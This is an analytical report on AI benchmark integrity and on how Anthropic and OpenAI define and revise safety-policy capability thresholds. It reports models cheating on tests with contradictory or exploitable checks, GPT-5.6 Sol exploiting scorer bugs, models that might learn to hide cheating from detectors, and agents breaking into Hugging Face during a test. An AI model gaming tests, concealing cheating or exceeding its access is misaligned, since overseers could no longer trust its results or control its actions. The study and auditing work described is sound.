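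A written rule is more effective when the dispute is about which model was tested. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters to Arena's leaderboard. Arena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to revise its policy. Under the 2026 rules, a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ.

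### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Ordinary benchmark results don't show whether a model passed by solving the task or by exploiting the tests. To tell these apart, Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They told models to follow the instructions and report the faulty test. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

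The researchers had an AI model write the contradictions. For the 349 tasks from SWE-bench, they also confirmed that the original correct solution failed the altered tests. The other 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when the researchers changed one expected answer. It cheated on 54% when they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. The rate was only 2.9% on LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the effects of changing the set-up are now more informative than the ranking.

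The wording of the instructions had a surprisingly large effect on cheating. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 was above 85% under the two looser wordings and 33% under the strictest. All four wordings forbade the model to edit the tests, which it couldn't do in that set-up anyway, but this ban evidently did little to discourage other ways of cheating. The strictest wording also told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not shape its program to pass. The wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the unaltered problems.

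On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording helped much less, but giving the models a way to stop helped some of them a great deal:

| Model | Looser wording | Strict wording | Strict wording with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller fall |

The last column shows a flaw in the main experiment. The instructions told a model to stop when it found a flawed test, but the harness kept reporting failures and prompting it to try again. In the later version, a model could immediately end the run by submitting a set phrase asking for human help. Some of the original cheating was therefore a response to conflicting demands. Ambulance staff were in a similar position because they could not always meet their target honestly.

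These rates measure how often models cheat when an honest attempt can't succeed, so they don't show how often models cheat on ordinary benchmarks, where honest success is possible. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the altered versions of tasks that had originally been easy than on those that had been hard. A hard project can take so much work to understand that even a shortcut is difficult to find.

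*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a more general method and applies it to a suite of text-based games. The researchers build known opportunities to cheat into a test environment, so that a program can determine with certainty whether a model has used one. This avoids disputes about what the model meant to do, but it can miss cheating that doesn't use the planted opportunities.

### What audits of ordinary runs have found

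Several developers and benchmark designers now look for cheating in ordinary runs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used could be exploited. The company repaired the benchmarks, offered the repairs to their administrators, and then reviewed its models' runs with an AI judge and by hand. It found no significant cheating. But the repairs changed the benchmarks, so its scores may not be comparable with another developer's scores on the official versions.

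In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the developer of an AI office assistant reports four confirmed cases of score manipulation in 4,352 runs, or about 0.1%, all from repeated attempts at the same task. The developer attributes them mainly to defects in the task and its scoring, not to a strategy by the model. That all four came from one task supports this explanation. The low rate is less informative, because the developer was auditing its own product and confirmed a case only when it could link a specific action to manipulation of the score.

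Both audits depend on what counts as cheating, which *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines unusually carefully. It counts an exploit attempt only if the model carries out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. Attempts that fail or that the model later reverses still count. A model's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted finding.

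The benchmark's designers did not count the eleven remaining borderline cases as exploits, but they published them with the rest of the audit data, so readers who disagree can redo the count. USAID's reference sheets recorded changes to a definition but did not list borderline cases.

Some models may also be more inclined to cheat than others, whatever the test. *why do models task game*, a 2026 study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that cheated more on long tasks also invented more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The paper calls this weak evidence of a general tendency, since each developer's priorities could explain both.

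### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 cheating became frequent enough to undermine a leading measure of AI progress. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. It defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task did not allow. Its estimate of the 50% time horizon depended on what it did with those attempts:

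| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours. A result of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of every model METR had measured.

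A small made-up case shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves $s = 2$ honestly, fails $f = 2$ and cheats on $c = 6$. Its success rate is then

$$\frac{s}{s+f+c} = 20\%, \qquad \frac{s}{s+f} = 50\%, \qquad \frac{s+c}{s+f+c} = 80\%,$$

if the scorer counts the cheating as failure, discards it or counts it as success. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have solved none of the six, or all of them. Its honest success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the runs contain no evidence about where in that range it falls.

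The time horizon magnifies the difference because results on a few long tasks can greatly shift the point where METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. If the model fails most of these tasks, the crossing falls within the range of task lengths tested. If it passes them, the crossing lies beyond the longest task, and its position there depends only on the assumed shape of the curve.

The cheating was not spread evenly across the tasks, so discarding those attempts left METR with a small, biased sample and no data for several informative long tasks. This is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

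METR appears to have had a rule before the run that cheating attempts count as failures, which it calls "our standard methodology". *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, reports that METR had already applied this rule to an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 5.7 hours under the rule and 13 hours otherwise. The June report doesn't cite a dated version of the rule, so readers can't check exactly how METR had defined cheating in advance.

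The choice of rule for scoring cheating changed the result by a factor of about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The definition and the tasks were the same, but the rule had become the main influence on the result.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The lowest depended heavily on how well METR had detected cheating and on its decision to count each case as a failure. The middle one lacked data where it mattered most. The highest was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

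A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before the report could be published, so the verification was not fully independent. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

The advance rule determined which number METR would report under its standard method, so METR could not choose between 11.3 and 270 hours according to which it preferred. But the rule could not show what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on the long tasks without exploiting loopholes. To learn that, METR would have had to close the loopholes and run the model again. Similarly, investigators in a clinical trial can state in advance that they will count every patient who drops out as a treatment failure. This stops them from picking a convenient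 rule later, but the trial still can't show how those patients would have fared.

The 11.3-hour figure has a clear meaning as a measure of what the model will do when given a task. A customer who wants working software built within the stated rules gains nothing when the model passes by cheating, so those attempts should count as failures. As a measure of what the model is capable of, the figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. For that purpose, 11.3 hours is at best a lower estimate, and only if METR caught nearly all the cheating. The written rule fixed the calculation method, but readers can still interpret the result as a measure of either behavior or capability.

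### How well the defences work

Hiding the tests had the strongest measured effect. When Zhong and colleagues hid them on their SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell to near zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected cases. But models also did worse on the ordinary benchmark, because they could no longer check their work. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored most of their performance on that benchmark. Read-only access only prevented models from cheating by changing the tests, so it helped most with models that relied on that method, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

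Fresh questions protect against a different problem, which is that a model may have seen the old ones in training. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones, though this is a small sample and the recent problems may have been harder. Even a steady supply of new questions can include repeats. In Singh and colleagues' sample of Arena traffic, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

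Benchmarks also drift when the mix of questions changes. The share of Arena's questions in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left the site early has a rating based on a different mix of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a changing mix of two kinds of task. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking changed.

Isolated scoring keeps the grading material out of the model's reach. The developer of Occamy-1.0 adds this material only after the model's run has ended and can no longer change. The model's low rate of confirmed cheating is consistent with this precaution working, but the developer did not report a comparison with runs that lacked it. Isolation may become more important as agents improve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR concluded in August that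 the agents were apparently trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Reviewing transcripts after a run misses much of the cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave two AI models transcripts of runs known to be dishonest. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some of the cheating models had given a plausible technical reason for what they did, and the reviewer accepted it. If reviewers catch 60% of cheating runs and the rule counts those runs as failures, the other 40% still count as successes. METR does not state what share of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating it believes it caught.

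A reviewer who looks for signs of intent in a model's reasoning will also miss some cases. In the study of DeepSeek v4 Pro, the reasoning of models that misrepresented their work often contained no plan to deceive. This supports the decision by OWE-Bench's designers to judge actions and treat stated reasons as optional evidence.

A written rule against cheating is the easiest defence to add, but its effect is the least predictable. For GPT-5, it nearly eliminated cheating on short problems but left it above 50% on large ones until the model also had a way to stop. In a metric definition, such a rule also specifies how the scorer should treat cheating that still occurs. None of these experiments tested every defence on the same models and tasks, so a strict ranking would be premature. Hiding the tests relies less on the model's compliance or a reviewer's judgment than a rule or a review does.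 It does not stop a developer from picking the best of 27 variants, and the only direct remedy anyone has proposed for that is to limit the entries and publish all the scores.

The rate of detected cheating is a metric, and models can adapt to it. A developer that trains a model not to set off a cheating detector might get one that cheats less or one that hides its cheating better. METR was partly reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, and it praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR also observed substantial awareness of the test environment in the model's reasoning. It writes that it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a company's internal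 systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

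## Thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

Companies that build the most capable AI models also use tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They publish *capability thresholds* in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise certain protections once a model reaches them. Unlike an aid programme, which gains by reaching its target, a developer faces extra cost and delay when its model reaches a threshold, so it has a reason to test lightly or read the definition narrowly.

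The developer usually defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders can compare dated versions of the developer's policy with its later decisions to see what changed and how close its models were to the threshold at the time. They can't easily check the developer's stated reasons for each change.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants warning of the point at which AI systems could greatly speed up the development of their own successors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has defined that point in several ways:

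| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | A 50% success rate on listed tests of autonomy (no separate threshold for research) |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 2.1 and 2.2, 31 March and 14 May 2025 | The same two abilities as separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
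| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The same, with "progress" defined as overall AI capabilities |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or doubling the rate of progress through automated research |

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) precisely identified the data source as a list of tasks developed in consultation with ARC Evals (now METR). The phrase "50% aggregate success rate" was less precise. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy think tank IAPS, quotes a fuller rule: a model had to pass at least half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as passing a task. A model that succeeded one time in ten on half the tasks and never on the rest would therefore cross the threshold with an average success rate of 5%, which makes the rule much more cautious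 than the short phrase suggests.

A year later Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of that version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others it thought better. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Version 2.0 relaxed two of the requirements Anthropic had missed, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. Anthropic made both changes openly and had plausible reasons for them.

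Version 2.0 also introduced the research threshold, whose wording is reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Staff now had to make a case that the model was far enough below the threshold, using whatever evidence they judged best, instead of running a fixed list of tests. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The indicator changed from a score on known tasks to the ability to do a job, and the data source was no longer fixed.

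The acceleration threshold was more exact. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measures progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. It estimates average yearly growth between 2018 and 2024, then asks whether the world's most capable model will make two years of that growth in one:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35, \qquad 35^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

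Anthropic rounds the result to about 1,000-fold. The 4.2 is growth in the computing power used for training, the 2.8 is the effect of better algorithms, and the 3 is the effect of improvements made after the main training. The first two come from published estimates and the third is informal. Changing the 3 to 2 would have lowered the threshold to about 550-fold, and changing it to 4 would have raised it to about 2,200-fold. Even with this informal estimate, the metric definition was nearly complete, with a formula, a baseline period and named sources.

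Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. If the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow either one's judgment and aim to clarify the text in the next update.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This only works for fairly weak models. METR has estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, longer than any task in that range.

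On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher. It also wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The safety reports published with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, called system cards, had given the same warning. Anthropic therefore relied partly on judgment to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

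The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. This is a useful protection against weak tests, but Anthropic also decided what counted as showing otherwise. The company also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which partly overlaps with the argument that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required. The report made a mistaken classification less harmful, but outsiders still could not check the classification itself.

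Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Readers noticed that its new acceleration test could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. If progress rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity, because researchers still have to wait for computers, doubling their productivity would speed up progress by about 41%. Doubling the rate of progress would require them to be four times as productive.

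### The test of a twofold acceleration

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares progress with two baselines. Let $r$ be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, on a scale where two years' normal progress in one year counts as double. Let $r_E$ be the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, and $r_F$ the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three generations of models. The acceleration condition is

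$$r \ge 2\max(r_E, r_F).$$

Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Even without any measured acceleration, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

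Using two baselines can exclude cases in which AI makes a large difference. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would have cut it to threefold. If AI tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the rate it would otherwise have had, since $9 = 3^2$. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress would have to reach 81-fold a year. Anthropic addressed this kind of case in July, arguing that a steady overall rate gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. The argument fits Anthropic's aim of catching runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold this way.

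The newer definition also leaves more to estimate. Version 2.2 specified its measure and baseline years, but the newer definition names no index of "aggregate capabilities" and no data source for one. Its baselines exclude significant help from AI, so Anthropic will find them harder to observe directly as its staff use AI more. Two careful analysts could therefore apply the July wording to the same year and disagree about whether progress had doubled. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

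### Changes to what a threshold requires

A developer can also weaken a threshold without redefining it, by promising to do less when a model reaches it. In version 1.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models if it could not meet the corresponding safety requirements. It added that dangerous models from other companies would not justify catastrophic risk from its own.

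Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its third level, ASL-3. The standard no longer had to stop employees from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if they had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that such thefts added little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. It called the revision minor, but made it in the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

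Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 went further by separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if the company has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

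The promised security also changed. In 2025, crossing AI R&D-5 would have required, at a minimum, protection against states trying to steal the model's weights. By July 2026, Anthropic recommended roughly that level of security for the industry, but in its own plan for this threshold it promised ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. These are real commitments, but crossing the AI research threshold no longer had the same consequences as in 2025.

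Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits information that matters to the assessment. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it also has no duty to have the report checked. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, has been able to request a review regardless.

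### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cyber levels

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. Under it, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. A model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

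OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, according to The Decoder. An internal group advises management on whether the safeguards are good enough, and management decides.

These definitions describe what an attacker could do with the model but don't specify a test score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, said the High threshold sounded vague and objected to its emphasis on "automating", since a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before automating their work. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but OpenAI placed a model at that level less than 17 months after publishing the definition.

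In late 2025 OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable at cybersecurity but below its High threshold, and expected later models to cross it soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was doing so as a precaution and did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'". The safeguards were the same under either description, but only Altman said that the model had reached the threshold.

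The decision led OpenAI to train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and to use automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI acted before it had proof, as a safety threshold should require when tests are inconclusive.

OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began a limited release.

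The Critical threshold is hard to apply on time because its safeguards are supposed to protect people during development. Astra was already capable enough to raise the concern when OpenAI reached its August conclusion. A developer that waits for clear test results may spend weeks working on a Critical model under safeguards designed for a High one. Earlier and more frequent testing would shorten that period, but low scores can be hard to trust when models recognise tests.

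OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as models approached its thresholds. It confirmed this on 18 August, between its warning about Astra and the final designation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone comparing Astra with a later Critical model will need to know which version of the definition OpenAI used for each.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

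OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The group read the framework as requiring them for any model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, as it did this one.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to the system card, where it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's interpretation, it could release the model without these safeguards if it judged that the model lacked such autonomy.

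The system card either clarified an ambiguous framework or reinterpreted one that required the safeguards for every High model. Either way, OpenAI published the explanation with the model that depended on it. Revising the framework earlier would have been more convincing, especially if the revision had also defined long-range autonomy and explained how to measure it. OpenAI would then have had to choose a test before knowing whether its new model needed the safeguards.

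After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented safeguards against misaligned models used widely inside the company (Fortune, 2026). The breach shows why such safeguards matter, but it can't settle what the February wording meant.

### The case for revising a threshold and the case against

Developers argue that they wrote the early thresholds before they knew how to measure the dangers. In a post explaining version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By then its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Passing made low risk hard to demonstrate but did not prove high risk. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available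 by the time such trials finished.

Anthropic also argues that one company may be unable to keep the original promises alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help. If one careful developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace. It considered openly rewriting the policy more honest than defining its higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, broadly agrees that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

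Critics of revision point out that a promise to respect a threshold is easy to keep while models are far below it. The promise matters most when a model comes close to the threshold and competitors are gaining. If the company can rewrite the promise then, it mainly binds the company when it is easy to keep. Both companies have given critics grounds for concern. Before its 2025 revision, OpenAI had promised not to release a model above "medium" risk. Under the new policy, it would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The experts in Fortune's report were divided, and some praised OpenAI for publishing the update.

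The same revision removed persuasion from the framework's main categories. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the first version had set a Critical threshold for content able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interest. No later model can cross that threshold under the framework, however persuasive. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

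The record partly supports both arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic for ASL-3 and OpenAI for High and Critical cyber capability, so the thresholds did influence what the companies did. But Anthropic loosened its commitments most at higher levels, where the safeguards would be hardest to provide and its models were getting closer to the research threshold. That timing is consistent with both learning from experience and avoiding difficult safeguards, and the documents are not enough to tell these motives apart.

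A developer could make revisions to its safety policy easier to judge by assessing its next model under both the old and new versions. For example, a model might be able to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work but not replace the whole research staff, and it might not have doubled the rate of progress. It would cross AI R&D-4 under the 2025 policy but not the automated research threshold of July 2026. It might still face some scrutiny under the newer policy, which has another threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Publishing both results would show how much the decision depended on the rewrite, much as the World Bank uses split ratings to assess a project against its old and new targets.

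### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they define and assess their thresholds for identifying catastrophic risks. Developers must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, as Fortune (2026) noted in reporting on the Midas Project's complaint. Unclear wording in a framework can therefore lead to a legal dispute.

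The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires signatories to divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore define a higher one. When a company updates its safety framework, it must include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

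Much of this resembles the indicator reference sheet that USAID required:

| Part of a reference sheet | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Precise definition | A description of the thresholds and how the developer assesses them | Measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities |
| Data source and calculation method | No fixed source or formula for each threshold | No fixed source or formula for each tier |
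| Record of changes | New text and justification within 30 days of a material change | Version number, date and reasons |

Neither set of rules requires linking, so a company can justify a new threshold without reporting how its existing models would score under it. California's deadline also lets a company change a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change up to a month later. Anthropic's policy is stricter about timing, because it commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect.

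Companies can also keep their legal compliance framework separate from their better-known safety policy. Anthropic does this, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). To learn whether the law requires an explanation for a changed threshold, a reader must first find out which document contains the legally relevant version.
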